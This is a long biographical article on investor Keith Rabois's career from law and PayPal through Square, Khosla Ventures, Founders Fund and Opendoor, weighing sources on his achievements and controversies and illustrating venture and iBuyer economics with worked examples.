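# Keith Rabois: his career from PayPal and Square to Khosla Ventures

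## Legal training and executive jobs, 1988 to 2013

Keith Rabois (born 1969) is an American technology executive and venture investor. He trained as a lawyer, left the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell for the internet business in 2000, and spent most of the next thirteen years in senior jobs at young companies, the best known of which were PayPal and Square. In 2013 he became a full-time investor at Khosla Ventures. He left for Founders Fund in 2019 and returned in 2024 to Khosla Ventures, where he is now a managing director. He also co-founded the home-buying company Opendoor and the online retail group OpenStore, and he often argues in public, mainly on X.

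Rabois has twice been a chief operating officer (COO), the executive who runs a company's daily business under the chief executive. He also made angel investments on the side for years, which means he put his own money into companies, usually when they were just starting. He later joined a venture capital firm, which invests other people's money in young private companies in return for shares.

The dates and titles of Rabois's early jobs are easy to find, and sources mostly agree on them. His achievements there are harder to establish, because the fullest descriptions come from him or from people who were hiring him or parting ways with him at the time.

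### Stanford, Harvard and the law

Rabois entered Stanford in 1988 to study political science, already planning on law school. In Generating Alpha's *Keith Rabois* (2026), a podcast interview, he recalled that on the first day of his freshman year another student, Peter Thiel, came to his dorm room to deliver the second issue of a new campus newspaper, The Stanford Review. Thiel had helped found the paper and would later co-found PayPal. Rabois wrote for the Review, then edited it and recruited for it, and he got to know Thiel well. He said he never expected a business connection to come of it. For a while he took the same path as Thiel, going to law school, clerking for an appeals court judge, and joining Sullivan & Cromwell. Rabois stayed at the firm for three and a half years, whereas Thiel had quit within months.

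In January 1992 Rabois, then a first-year law student, shouted homophobic abuse toward a Stanford lecturer's home, according to Stanford University News Service's *Officials condemn homophobic incident; no prosecution planned*. He wrote to the student newspaper that he had meant to be outrageous enough to make others feel freer to speak. University officials condemned the episode but brought no disciplinary case, because their rules on harassing speech covered only abuse directed at a person face to face.

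The Stanford Daily's *Unworthy of Stanford* also reports that he was at Stanford Law School in 1992, but his law degree is from Harvard, in 1994. An American law degree takes three years, so he probably transferred after his first year.

After Harvard, he clerked for a year for Edith H. Jones, a federal appeals judge on the Fifth Circuit whom he called his hero. At Sullivan & Cromwell he worked mainly on antitrust lawsuits, with some white-collar criminal defense and intellectual property cases. He told Generating Alpha that the returns to law school fall off after the first year, but that the training has been useful to him ever since because it helps in negotiations, where one side may accept more legal risk in exchange for a better price. He argued that a businessperson and an outside lawyer rarely understand each other well enough to make that trade, while someone who understands both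 business and law can make it alone. He gave the example of YouTube, where he says he assessed the intellectual property risk at its founding for both the company and its investors.

He left the firm in February 2000, near the peak of the internet bubble. A college friend, whose earlier startup the search engine Excite had bought, was helping to start another company and thought of him. Rabois said experienced people were so scarce that startups were hiring management consultants and "recovering lawyers like me." Six or seven weeks later the market collapsed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Square hires Keith Rabois, Silicon Valley veteran and investor*, the startup he had joined failed before he went to work for Thiel at PayPal. Short accounts of his career often conflate the two companies.

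### PayPal

According to LittleSis, an online database of influential people and their connections, Rabois was an executive vice president at PayPal from November 2000 to November 2002, responsible for business development and policy. Much of the business development work involved dealing with organizations that could shut the company down. Rabois described his job as using politics and the law to defend PayPal against eBay, Visa and Mastercard, and later against pressure from the US Treasury.

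PayPal was in serious trouble when Rabois joined. It was formed early in 2000 by the merger of Confinity, the company of Thiel and the engineer Max Levchin, and Elon Musk's X.com. In Sequoia Capital's podcast history *PayPal*, the former PayPal executive Roelof Botha recalled that the managers forced out two chief executives within six months. Musk was the second, and Thiel replaced him. At its worst, fraud was costing PayPal $10 million a month.

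eBay became PayPal's main source of transactions because buyers and sellers there used PayPal to avoid mailing checks. This dependence was a problem for PayPal because eBay had its own payment service, Billpoint, and set the site's rules. In STVP's *Negotiating with eBay* (2024), a PayPal veteran compared eBay to a giant Wal-Mart in which a separate company ran all the cash registers. The owner of such a store would have good reason to want its own registers. PayPal had to adjust each time eBay changed its policies toward outside vendors, and when Billpoint formed a partnership with Visa, PayPal responded with a debit card that paid cash back. PayPal won by a wide margin. The Cato Institute's *Who Killed PayPal* puts the share of eBay auctions that accepted Billpoint at around 25 percent for months, while PayPal's share rose above 70 percent.

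PayPal also depended on Visa and Mastercard. Many customers paid into PayPal by credit card, which required the networks' permission, and either network could withdraw it. PayPal's filings with the US securities regulator provide good support for this part of Rabois's account. The blog post *More on PayPal* reproduces a passage from the filings disclosing that in late 2000, about when Rabois arrived, Mastercard threatened to cut PayPal off unless it changed some of its practices immediately. After a series of meetings, PayPal altered its system. In 2001 Visa objected that some of PayPal's practices broke Visa's operating rules, and PayPal made further changes.

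State regulators were unsure how to treat PayPal, which held customers' money without being a bank. A source in American Banker's *PayPal Veterans Share State Licensing War Stories* remembered that their first instinct was to treat it as an unapproved bank and ban it. A speaker from the company says in Stanford eCorner's *Paypal is Not a Bank* (2004) that PayPal argued it did not lend out deposits as a bank does, so the danger that justifies banking rules did not arise. States could instead license it as a money transmitter, a business that moves funds for others. PayPal received its California license on 24 September 2002, two months before Rabois left, according to the California Department of Financial Institutions (2005). At the federal level, the Patriot Act of 2001 tightened the rules against money laundering, which would naturally have drawn the Treasury's attention to a payments startup,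 but there is only Rabois's own word that the Treasury became an adversary and that he helped to hold it off.

The dangers Rabois describes were real, but how much he did to meet them is much less certain. Other people at PayPal worked on the same problems, including John Muller, its long-serving general counsel, who had joined before the company went public. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of Square, later told the Los Angeles Times that Rabois had taken on very hard problems at PayPal and "solved all of them," but Dorsey had not worked there and had just hired Rabois. In the same article, Thiel, who had been Rabois's boss, praised him for working out what is going on at a company and what it will take to move it forward. Thiel's praise is better evidence, but it is unspecific, and he was also an old friend.

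In 2002 eBay stopped competing with PayPal and bought it for $1.5 billion. The press later named PayPal's early staff the "PayPal Mafia" because so many of them founded and funded other companies, often with one another's money. The group includes Musk, Thiel, Levchin, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and two of YouTube's founders. Rabois attributes the group's closeness to PayPal's hiring. Levchin filled the engineering team with friends and friends of friends, and Thiel chose most of the business staff. Rabois describes them as an odd crowd, and Levchin once said on stage that Rabois was the most normal of them. Thiel, Hoffman and Levchin each later employed him again.

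### Epoch Innovations, LinkedIn and Slide

The Los Angeles Times reported that Rabois worked at Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund, and then ran a company in which Thiel had invested. That company was probably Epoch Innovations, a neuroscience business where LittleSis lists him as COO from December 2003 to December 2004. It was his first job running a company's operations, and later coverage of his career rarely mentions it.

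In January 2005 he moved to LinkedIn, the professional networking site, as vice president of business and corporate development, a role that generally covers partnerships and acquisitions. He had invested in YouTube as an angel, and he has said that he put its founders in LinkedIn's spare office space so that he could see them often.

He left in May 2007 for Slide, Levchin's new company, which made small entertainment applications for Facebook and MySpace. As executive vice president he handled strategy and partnerships, and his projects included a virtual payments product. According to a LittleSis profile, Slide became the world's leading social entertainment company during his tenure, though the phrase reads like the company's own publicity. Slide was prominent among early Facebook developers. Google bought it in August 2010, and Levchin joined Google.

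Rabois did not go with him. By then many of his former colleagues had founded companies or become investors, and the host of the Generating Alpha interview asked why he had kept taking jobs. Rabois replied that he had seen no other realistic choice, because he knew roughly what venture capitalists did but had too little exposure to the work to try it. He gave a slightly different reason in an interview for *Ex-Square executive Keith Rabois joining Khosla Ventures* (Helft, 2013). He said he had long thought about investing professionally, but the chance to work with people like Levchin and Dorsey had kept him in startups.

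### Square

Dorsey, who had helped create Twitter, started Square in 2009. Its product was a small card reader that plugged into a smartphone and let people such as market traders and piano teachers take credit cards. Customers signed on the phone's screen with a finger, and Square kept a percentage of each sale. Rabois joined in August 2010. He and Dorsey barely knew each other, and the introduction came from Gideon Yu, who had led Khosla Ventures' investment in Square, rather than from a PayPal colleague as usual.

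Square's card readers had problems, its product was late, and it was struggling with credit processing and risk. A merchant who takes payments and disappears can leave a processor like Square to cover the refunds. PayPal had nearly failed because of a similar problem, which partly explains why Dorsey wanted someone from PayPal. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that Rabois joined as general manager. He had the COO title by January 2011, though later biographies say he held it from the day he arrived.

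According to *Keith Rabois Leaves Top Operating Role At Square* (2013), which drew on his biography in the startup database CrunchBase, Rabois developed most of Square outside the product, including marketing, communications, business development, distribution, human resources and risk management. Dorsey remained in charge of the product. Rao (2015) recalled in *Twitter just got a new CEO. So what happens to Square?* that Rabois once compared his role to that of "an emergency room doctor" who sorts problems by urgency and fixes them. In 2011 Dorsey returned to Twitter as head of product while remaining Square's chief executive, and he walked between the two offices. Rao thought one could argue that Square almost had a second chief executive in Rabois at that time. She also described him as generally well liked by the staff.

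Square grew fast while Rabois was there. The figures below come from press reports at the time and Square's statements when he left. A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for part of it.

| | August 2010 | January 2011 | January 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 17 to 30, depending on the source | 52 full-time | about 500 |
| Customers | under 1,000 active merchants | 30,000 to 50,000 new accounts a month | over 3 million able to take cards |
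| Payments, annualized | no figure | no figure | over $10 billion |
| Valuation | $40 million | about $240 million | about $3.25 billion |

The sources disagree about how small Square was at the start. American Banker's *Square COO Rabois Resigns; Sarah Friar Is Acting COO* reports 17 employees. Rabois's farewell statement, printed in full in Thomas (2013), *After Disagreements With Jack Dorsey, Square COO Keith Rabois Is Out*, mentions 17 engineers, all reporting to Dorsey. Dorsey's statement says there were fewer than 30 employees, and the Los Angeles Times called Square a 30-person company. Rabois and Dorsey were probably both right, since Rabois counted only engineers and Dorsey counted everyone. American Banker probably mistook the number of engineers for the total staff.

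The "under 1,000" figure counts merchants who were actively using Square before its public launch in October 2010, while the "over 3 million" figure counts everyone able to accept cards through Square, including people who had signed up and seldom or never used it. Dividing one by the other would greatly exaggerate the growth. The $10 billion is the money that passed through Square to merchants, and Square kept only a small share of it. But the volume was rising quickly. The Next Web's *Square loses a key exec as COO Keith Rabois exits* (2013) reports that the annual rate rose by $2 billion between September and November 2012.

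Some of this can be tied to the departments Rabois ran. In the Los Angeles Times interview *Square's Keith Rabois talks about the mobile payments start-up's new funding*, he said that Square used data from social networks and other sources to approve 95 percent of applicants in under a minute, without a credit check. This approach to risk management, which he oversaw, opened card payments to very small sellers whom a conventional credit check might have kept out. He also oversaw Square's first real marketing budget. Until then the company had spread by word of mouth. Square had just raised $27.5 million after talks with a few investors who had longstanding ties to its leaders. One of them was Botha, Rabois's old PayPal colleague, who was by then at the venture firm Sequoia Capital and joined Square's board.

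However, the product was Dorsey's, and tens of thousands of people a month were already signing up before the marketing began. Starbucks put $25 million into Square in 2012 and installed its payment system in 7,000 American stores, and Dorsey's name surely helped. Square also kept growing after Rabois left. By the autumn of 2014 investors were rumored to value it at $6 billion, which could mean that it never depended on him or that he had left a sound organization behind. The reassignment of his duties is the best independent sign of how much responsibility he had. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, took on much of the operating work for some months, and then Square hired Françoise Brougher from Google to run business, sales and operations. In September 2012, four months before Rabois left, Dorsey had said that Rabois deserved to be called a founder of the company.

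### The resignation

Square announced on 24 January 2013 that Rabois had resigned. The only reason he gave was that he wanted to be "doing something different every day." Dorsey thanked him and wished him well. That evening the journalist Kara Swisher reported, citing unnamed sources, that disagreements between the two men were part of the reason he left.

The next day, Rabois wrote in a blog post that a New York lawyer had threatened to sue him and Square on behalf of a male employee, alleging sexual harassment, unless they paid millions of dollars. Helft (2013) reported his response in *Square loses No. 2 exec amid sexual harassment accusations*. Rabois said the relationship had begun in 2010, before the man worked at Square, and that he had encouraged him to apply for a job there. He wrote that the relationship was consensual, that the man never reported to him and neither gained nor lost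 anything at work because of it, and that Square had known nothing until the lawyer's threat. He called the demand a "shakedown" and said he had resigned to spare his colleagues the distraction of a lawsuit. He conceded that continuing the relationship after the man joined the company had been poor judgment, as Reuters reported in *Square COO Quit After Sex Harassment Accusation*.

Square's spokesman used the same phrase, saying the company had investigated and had "not found evidence to support any claims," but that Rabois had shown "poor judgment" and damaged his standing as a leader there. The finding deserves some weight, but Square issued it only about two weeks after first hearing of the allegations. Reuters reported that the company had hired a San Francisco lawyer, Richard Curiale, to investigate, and Thomas reported in *Square Is Paying For Its Ex-COO's Legal Defense In Sexual Harassment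 Claim* that Curiale was also representing both Square and Rabois. An outside investigator with no client in the case would have been more persuasive. Square was also paying Rabois's legal costs, though Thomas noted that companies normally do this unless an employee has clearly done wrong. The employee's lawyer did not answer reporters' questions, so the public never heard his client's side in any detail.

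The role of the reported quarrel with Dorsey is less clear. It may have been real and made the parting easier, or Swisher's sources may have known that something was wrong without knowing what. Square cited the relationship in its explanation and did not mention a quarrel.

Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, sat on Square's board. He told Helft in February 2013 that he had been given full access to the results of the investigation and was comfortable with the conclusion that Rabois had made only an error of judgment. Khosla had seen more than any outsider, but he was not neutral, because his firm owned a large stake in Square and he was explaining why he had just hired Rabois. Helft reported on 26 February that the employee had not filed a lawsuit. No later suit is publicly known, so neither man's account appears to have been tested in court.

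## Investing at Khosla Ventures and Founders Fund

Rabois had been investing his own money for years when Khosla hired him. He told Generating Alpha that his first five angel investments were LinkedIn, Palantir, Yelp, YouTube and Xoom. Palantir sells data-analysis software, Yelp collects customers' reviews of local businesses, and Xoom ran an online service for sending money abroad. He found all five through PayPal. People he knew there had started four of the companies, and Kevin Hartz, who founded Xoom, had been an early investor in PayPal. Rabois said he was picking the PayPal people he thought would make successful founders, not going out and meeting startups.

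He had seen many of them work through PayPal's worst months, whereas an outside investor would have had little more than a pitch to go on. That gave him an advantage, but it also makes the five investments weak evidence of how well he could judge strangers. He said that all five thrived, but also that he started "four for five," so he seems to regard one as a lesser success. His profit also depended on how much he put into each company and when he sold.

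As an angel investor, Rabois joined the boards of Yelp and Xoom, whereas many angels do little more than write a check. He considers those two investments his most formative because serving on a board is close to what a venture capitalist does. He gave YouTube similar help with its legal risks and with spare office space at LinkedIn. He calls this role "consigliere," after the adviser in the Godfather films. A consigliere suggests ways to think about a problem, questions a chief executive whom others are afraid to question, and keeps that lonely person company.

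In the late 2000s he invested more often and outside the PayPal circle, including in the home-rental site Airbnb, alongside Hartz. He also backed Lyft and the online course seller Udemy. He still invested within his old network too, backing another of Hartz's companies, the ticketing business Eventbrite.

### Khosla Ventures, 2013 to 2019

Rabois joined Khosla Ventures in February 2013, a month after leaving Square. His job was to help choose investments and advise founders the firm had backed. He agreed to invest only on the firm's behalf, so he would not be tempted to keep the best deals for himself.

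Helft reported that scores of venture capitalists and companies approached Rabois after he left Square. Rabois said he chose Khosla Ventures for its focus on helping entrepreneurs, and that writing the check was the least interesting part of the business. In *Vinod Khosla and Keith Rabois on Building and Investing in Enduring Companies* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Uncapped*, he gave the more personal reason that Khosla had taught him a lot while on Square's board, above all that "the team you build is the company you build." Rabois had also experienced the firm's bluntness while at Slide, when a Khosla Ventures partner called his revenue plan very mediocre, a criticism he now thinks was right.

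Khosla wanted Rabois for his operating experience. He told Helft that Rabois had "earned the right to advise entrepreneurs," and he still argued in the *Uncapped* interview that most people who advise founders have not earned that right.

The table lists the investments that biographies of Rabois mention most often. A company's first institutional investment is the first money it takes from a professional fund, rather than from friends or angel investors.

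| Company | Business | Whose money | Rabois's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | Restaurant delivery | Khosla Ventures | Led the first institutional investment |
| Affirm | Loans to shoppers at checkout | Khosla Ventures | Led the first institutional investment |
| Faire | Wholesale marketplace for small shops | Khosla Ventures | Led the first institutional investment |
| Stripe | Online payments | Khosla Ventures | Joined a round that Founders Fund led |
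| Ramp | Company cards and expense software | Founders Fund | Led |
| Trade Republic | German investing app | Founders Fund | Led |
| Aven | Credit cards backed by home equity | Founders Fund | Led |
| YouTube, Airbnb, Palantir, Lyft, Udemy, Eventbrite | Various | His own | Invested early |

Except for the Stripe row, the credits come from the current biography of Rabois by Khosla Ventures, his employer. Affirm is Levchin's company, so Rabois was still getting deals through his PayPal connections. The credit for Faire is less clear because The Information lists it among the deals he led at Founders Fund. Both sources could be right, since he may have led a later investment in Faire while at Founders Fund.

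The sources disagree most about Stripe. A biography from his Founders Fund years and 20VC's *Keith Rabois on Rejoining Khosla Ventures* (2024), the web page for a podcast interview, both say he led an investment in it. Khosla Ventures now says only that he "invested early." News reports from January 2014 support the weaker claim. According to The Irish Times' *PayPal challenger Stripe valued at $1.75bn*, Thiel led that month's $80 million round through Founders Fund, and Khosla Ventures was one of several other investors. Silicon Republic described Khosla as a new investor, and Stripe had already raised money in 2011 and 2012. Even "early" is generous, since Stripe was by then worth well over a billion dollars, and Khosla Ventures' home page lists Stripe under "Growth" and DoorDash under "Early."

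The confusion may come from the word "led." The firm that leads a round negotiates the price and usually puts in the most money. But investors also say a partner led a deal when he handled it inside his own firm, as Rabois may well have done with Stripe.

### What the rise of Stripe was worth

Stripe is a good example of how venture investors make money and how easy it is to misread the numbers. The 2014 round valued the company at $1.75 billion. In January 2019, just before Rabois left Khosla Ventures, investors valued it at $22.5 billion, almost 13 times as much. In February 2026, Stripe announced an offer to buy shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $159 billion, 91 times the 2014 figure.

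Khosla Ventures may have made less than 91 times its money, partly because of dilution. When a company issues new shares to raise money or pay staff, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of it. Suppose a fund had invested $10 million in 2014 (a hypothetical figure, since press reports did not break the round down by investor). It would have owned 0.57 percent of Stripe. If new shares made up a fifth of the company by 2026, the fund's stake would have fallen to 0.46 percent, worth about $727 million, or 73 times the investment.

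Venture firms commonly keep about a fifth of the profit, here $143 million, which would leave the fund's investors with roughly 58 times the amount invested. Those investors usually pay an annual fee as well, so part of their money never reaches a startup.

The timing of a sale matters just as much. Sacra, a research company that tracks private businesses, puts Stripe's valuation at $95 billion in March 2021 and $50 billion in 2023. Before dilution, a fund that sold at those prices would have made 54 times its money in 2021 but only 29 times in 2023. Growth also slowed, from about 67 percent a year between 2014 and 2019 to about 32 percent a year between 2019 and 2026. A fund's gain is only on paper until it sells, and selling is not always possible. Deciphr AI's machine summary, *20VC Exclusive Keith Rabois on Rejoining Khosla Ventures*, quotes the 20VC interview at length. In the interview,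 Rabois said that investors have historically had only short windows to turn their holdings into cash.

Stripe was also only one investment, and Rabois thinks a good fund holds roughly 30 to 50. If a fund split its money equally among 40 companies and 39 failed completely, a 73-fold gain on the last one would still return 1.8 times the whole fund before the firm's cut. Because one enormous success can pay for dozens of failures, Rabois looks for founders who might produce such a success and worries much less about avoiding losses.

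### Founders Fund, 2019 to 2024

In February 2019 Rabois moved to Founders Fund as a general partner, one of the senior investors who choose a firm's investments. Thiel, who had co-founded the firm, had employed him at PayPal, and that relationship was probably a major reason for the move.

His best-known investment there was Ramp, which gives companies credit cards and software for controlling employee spending. Rabois said it might be the most courageous investment he has made as a venture capitalist. Investors were then excited about Brex, an older startup with a similar card, and he conceded that following a rival that already has customers is usually a poor strategy. The price was also high for a seed round, the first small sum a startup raises. He relied on his knowledge of the payments business, where he had worked or invested for almost twenty years.

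Rabois credits Founders Fund with making him more rigorous about growth investing, which means buying into companies that are already large. This includes deciding whether to invest more in a company the fund has already backed when it raises again. He told 20VC that most growth funds "were pretty bad at what they were doing," and he prefers seed rounds, where there is less competition and an investor can still influence what the company becomes.

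### The return to Khosla Ventures

Two days before Christmas 2023, Rabois flew to Park City, Utah, for dinner with Khosla. According to The Information, by the end of the evening they had agreed he would return to Khosla Ventures in January as a managing director, the firm's most senior position. The firm had recently raised $3.1 billion in new funds.

Rabois told 20VC that he returned to Khosla Ventures partly for personal reasons and partly because he missed some of the things behind the firm's earlier results. He had occasionally thought about starting his own fund, but setting one up would have taken him away from founders. He said that in some ways he had never left Khosla Ventures, because he had stayed in close touch with Khosla and two other partners, and the two firms often invested in the same companies. For example, he said, they owned almost identical stakes in Traba, a Miami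 staffing startup.

After the move, Rabois kept working with companies he had backed at Founders Fund. Khosla Ventures' 2024 biography lists him on the boards of Affirm, Ramp and Faire, and he still sits on the last two. Khosla Ventures also opened a Miami office with Rabois as its first partner there, according to *Keith Rabois on Miami, 'pirate' founders, and Stanford's irrelevance to Silicon Valley* (Garfinkle, 2024). He told Garfinkle that he wanted the city to have three or four "iconic companies" within ten years.

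### How the two firms differ

The firms look for similar founders but decide on them differently. The partners at Khosla Ventures meet for hours every Monday, starting with the companies they already own and then debating new ones. Rabois said these debates made him a better investor and taught him about difficult technology. In the *Uncapped* interview, he recalled a startup that he and a junior colleague could not decide on. Khosla named the qualities that mattered most in a founder for that business, and the decision became easy because the founder was outstanding on all of them.

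Rabois said Founders Fund, "especially when I joined," worked more like a group of portfolio managers, each pursuing a separate strategy. He missed the preparation that the Monday meetings required.

The debates that sharpened Rabois's judgment at Khosla may also have led him to miss some good investments. A partner there can go ahead with an investment that colleagues doubt, but doing so uses up what Rabois calls social capital, the goodwill needed for the next disputed deal. A success restores it. He regrets not pushing harder for Rippling, which makes payroll and personnel software, and for the stock-trading app Robinhood. He went ahead with Faire despite concerns, and the investment succeeded. He recalled that the hard question was often whether to raise an offer, and that Khosla had historically been stricter about price than Founders Fund.

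The firms also treat founders differently once they have invested. Rabois said that Founders Fund provides the money, then leaves founders alone unless they ask for help. Khosla Ventures offers advice unprompted and systematically tries to pair each founder with the most suitable partner. But Rabois says that on a board he mostly asks questions and almost never tells a founder what the company must do.

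Khosla cites Founders' Choice, a survey in which founders rank the investors they have worked with, and says his firm is near the top of about 400. This suggests that founders like the approach. It is harder to establish whether it makes their companies more valuable, because a firm that picks better founders would look good even if its advice were useless.

Nearly all of this comparison comes from Rabois after he chose Khosla Ventures, and in the *Uncapped* interview Khosla was sitting beside him. He was fair to his former firm, saying it watches prices more carefully than most people think. But someone still at Founders Fund might describe getting out of founders' way as respect for people who know what they are doing.

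### How he chooses founders

Rabois looks for founders who either have one trait, such as intelligence, tenacity, strategic skill or judgment of people, to a greater degree than anyone else he has met, or combine abilities that rarely occur together. Levchin is his model for the rare combination. In December 2000, Hoffman told Rabois that Levchin was both a first-rate technologist and a first-rate business mind, and that fewer than five people in Silicon Valley were both. Rabois says this is still true. He credits Dorsey with combining three such abilities, in design, technology and strategy.

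Rabois claims that a really strong trait usually shows within three minutes. He asks founders about the company and why they are starting it, rather than taking them through their life stories as some investors do. Grit can be harder to spot, so he pays attention to anecdotes that might reveal it. One founder he backed had joined a new team at Uber two days before his colleagues were due to race in a triathlon. He had not trained and did not own a bicycle, so he rented a city bike and raced on it.

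Airbnb is Rabois's best example of a quick decision. He says that three minutes into Brian Chesky's pitch, he told Chesky it was the coolest thing since YouTube. Khosla disliked the company's original name and kept putting off the meeting, which Rabois calls a very costly decision. But he told this story long afterward, about a company that succeeded. Judging how reliable his quick impressions are would also require counting the founders who impressed him and failed, and those who didn't impress him and succeeded.

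Khosla agrees that a founder should be exceptional at something, but he gives more weight to how well the person rejects bad ideas and how fast they learn, which is hard to judge in three minutes. He sometimes argues for a position he does not believe in to see whether the founder will resist, and he almost never invests in people who always listen to him.

Rabois also has a prejudice against his own university. He told Garfinkle that "Stanford grads are like the Navy and you need pirates," and argued that Stanford undergraduates had not founded the companies that mattered in Silicon Valley's history. Garfinkle later thought she should have asked about Palantir, one of Rabois's first five investments, whose co-founders Thiel and Joe Lonsdale were both Stanford undergraduates.

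### The turn to AI

In the January 2026 *Uncapped* interview, Rabois said that he had invested in no AI companies before rejoining Khosla Ventures, and that about 70 percent of his investments since then had been in AI. He thought that without the move he would have either missed the AI wave entirely or invested recklessly.

He must have been counting only his own deals, because Khosla Ventures committed money to OpenAI in 2018, during his first period there. He said it had helped that he, Khosla and another partner had known OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman for a long time. The commitment was twice the size of any first investment the firm had made, and OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no plan for a product or revenue. The firm sent its own investors a letter of apology. When Rabois returned in 2024, his colleagues had been thinking about AI for years.

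The firm had decided around 2023 to avoid most "co-pilots," programs that help a person do a job, and to look for companies whose AI does the whole job. By January 2026 it had backed more than 30 of these, including startups building an AI oncologist and an AI chip designer.

Factory, one of Rabois's main AI investments, fits that preference. It sells software agents called Droids that write, test, review, document and deploy code. Khosla Ventures led its $150 million round in April 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, and Rabois joined the board, according to *Factory hits $1.5B valuation to build AI coding for enterprises*. The company told Crowdfund Insider that hundreds of thousands of developers used its tools every day and that its revenue had doubled every month for six months. That is a remarkable 64-fold increase, but without a starting figure we can't tell how large the revenue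 is.

Runlayer, another of his AI investments, makes software that lets companies see and control what their employees' AI agents are doing. Khosla Ventures and Felicis provided its $11 million seed round in November 2025. Felicis led a $30 million round in June 2026, and Khosla Ventures also took part. NFX's *Investing Profile* of Rabois lists both rounds among his deals, with Khosla as a co-investor. But Fortune (2026) attributed the enthusiasm to Khosla, who said he wanted "to buy every available dollar of the round," so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was Rabois's.

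Rabois has also called OpenAI "a monopoly business" in an interview with The Information, which noted that his firm is a large investor in OpenAI. Factory fits that view poorly, since one of its selling points is that customers can switch between models from different companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

Dina (2026) reported in *Khosla Ventures is raising up to $5.5bn, its biggest ever* that the firm was in talks in July 2026 to raise as much as $5.5 billion, its largest sum ever.

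## Founding Opendoor and OpenStore

While he was a partner at venture firms, Rabois co-founded Opendoor, which buys houses, and OpenStore, which bought small online shops. Both markets have many individual owners who rarely sell anything so large and who find selling slow and uncertain. The companies had much the same idea, which was to use software to estimate what a house or shop was worth and quickly make the owner a cash offer low enough to leave room for a profit. Opendoor earns its money back by repairing and reselling the houses, while OpenStore meant to do so by running the shops.

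Both companies also face what economists call adverse selection, because owners usually know more about their property than the software does. Even if the software's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, owners can refuse the low offers and will gladly accept the high ones. The company can therefore be right on average about everything it prices and still overpay for what it buys.

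### How an iBuyer makes or loses money on one house

An iBuyer is a company that buys homes directly from owners at a quoted price and resells them. In the table's example, which uses invented numbers, the company expects to resell a house for $360,000 and offers the owner $330,000.

| | Sells in four months at the expected price | Sells in seven months at 3 percent less |
|---|---|---|
| Resale price | $360,000 | $349,200 |
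| Purchase price | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| Repairs | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Holding cost (interest, taxes, insurance) at $2,000 a month | $8,000 | $14,000 |
| Selling costs | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Result | $3,000 profit | $13,800 loss |

The good sale earns less than 1 percent of the resale price, and that has to help pay for head office, software and advertising. The bad sale wipes out the profit on more than four good ones. An iBuyer could protect itself by offering less, but fewer owners would accept, and it needs many houses to spread its fixed costs over. If the market falls, all the houses it holds lose value together, and no single house can make up for those losses as one great success can in a venture fund.

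Opendoor's actual margins are thin too. Its third-quarter results, *Q3 2025 Open House*, work out to about $356,000 of revenue and $26,000 of gross profit per house sold. Gross profit is what remains after the purchase and repairs, before most other costs. After all costs, the company lost about $35,000 per house.

### Opendoor's first years

Rabois founded Opendoor with Eric Wu, JD Ross and Ian Wong. The company launched in the spring of 2014 and raised just under $10 million that July. Some accounts date the founding to 2013, probably because the founders were already working on it before the launch.

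Wu ran Opendoor, although the technology press treated it as Rabois's startup. According to Fortune (2025), Wu was chief executive until 2022 and also chaired the board from 2020. Rabois worked full-time at Khosla Ventures for Opendoor's first five years, so Wu deserves most of the credit and blame for how the company operated in that period.

Opendoor went public by merging with a shell company in December 2020, and its director biographies confirm the date. This kind of shell has no business of its own. It raises money from public investors and then looks for a private company to merge with, which takes over its stock market listing and cash. Opendoor's shell was the second in a series called Social Capital Hedosophia. The first had merged with the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic.

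By the summer of 2025, Opendoor had nearly been delisted from the Nasdaq, as Meenan (2025) recalled in *Opendoor Floats Plan to ‘Rebuild’ During Q3 Earnings Call*, and was worth less than $400 million.

### The return as chairman

On 10 September 2025, Opendoor (2025) announced that Rabois and Wu were rejoining the board, with Rabois as chairman, and Kaz Nejatian would become chief executive. Nejatian had been chief operating officer of Shopify, whose software runs many small online shops, including the ones OpenStore bought. Khosla Ventures and Wu invested $40 million in Opendoor as part of the deal, so Rabois's employer had a financial stake in his work as chairman.

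After the announcement, Opendoor's shares rose nearly 40 percent in after-hours trading, to a price that Asianet Newsable calculated would value the company at about $6 billion. Most of the stock's recovery had come earlier, during a summer rally that led some people to call Opendoor a meme stock, one that rises more on online enthusiasm than on results. Rabois had promoted the company on X.

Within a week, Rabois said he did not know why Opendoor had 1,400 employees. "We don't need more than 200," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *New Opendoor Chairman Keith Rabois says he doesn’t know why the company*). That would mean cutting six of every seven jobs. But in the plan it published in November, management expected fixed operating expenses to stay roughly steady while the company bought more houses, which is hard to reconcile with cuts on that scale.

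In November 2026, Nejatian reported that Opendoor's operations expense per home acquired had fallen 36 percent, measured over twelve months. A company could achieve that by buying many more houses, without anyone leaving, so the figure does not show how close Opendoor has come to 200 employees.

Rabois's board term lasts until the 2027 annual meeting, according to Opendoor's filing on the appointments. He was therefore probably still chairman in November 2026, although a board can change its chairman at any time.

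### Results under the new management

Nejatian thought the old Opendoor had behaved too much like an asset manager, and he wanted to buy and sell houses much faster. He also planned to add services such as mortgages, insurance and warranties. He told investors that buying a home would become as seamless as buying a Tesla, according to Real Estate News (2025).

Opendoor's first results after his arrival, for the third quarter of 2025, were poor. On a call that The Real Deal (2025) covered, the interim chief financial officer, Christy Schwartz, said, "These are the results of the old Opendoor." That was reasonable, because Nejatian had been in charge for only a few weeks of the quarter, and the houses Opendoor sold in it were mostly ones it had bought under his predecessors.

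The table compares that quarter with the same quarter in the years before and after. The 2026 figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's filing.

| | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.38 billion | $915 million | $1.02 billion |
| Gross margin | 7.6% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Net loss | $78 million | $90 million | $218 million |
| Homes bought | 3,504 | 1,169 | 4,865 |
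| Homes sold | 3,615 | 2,568 | 2,728 |
| Value of homes held at quarter's end | $2.15 billion | $1.05 billion | $2.57 billion |

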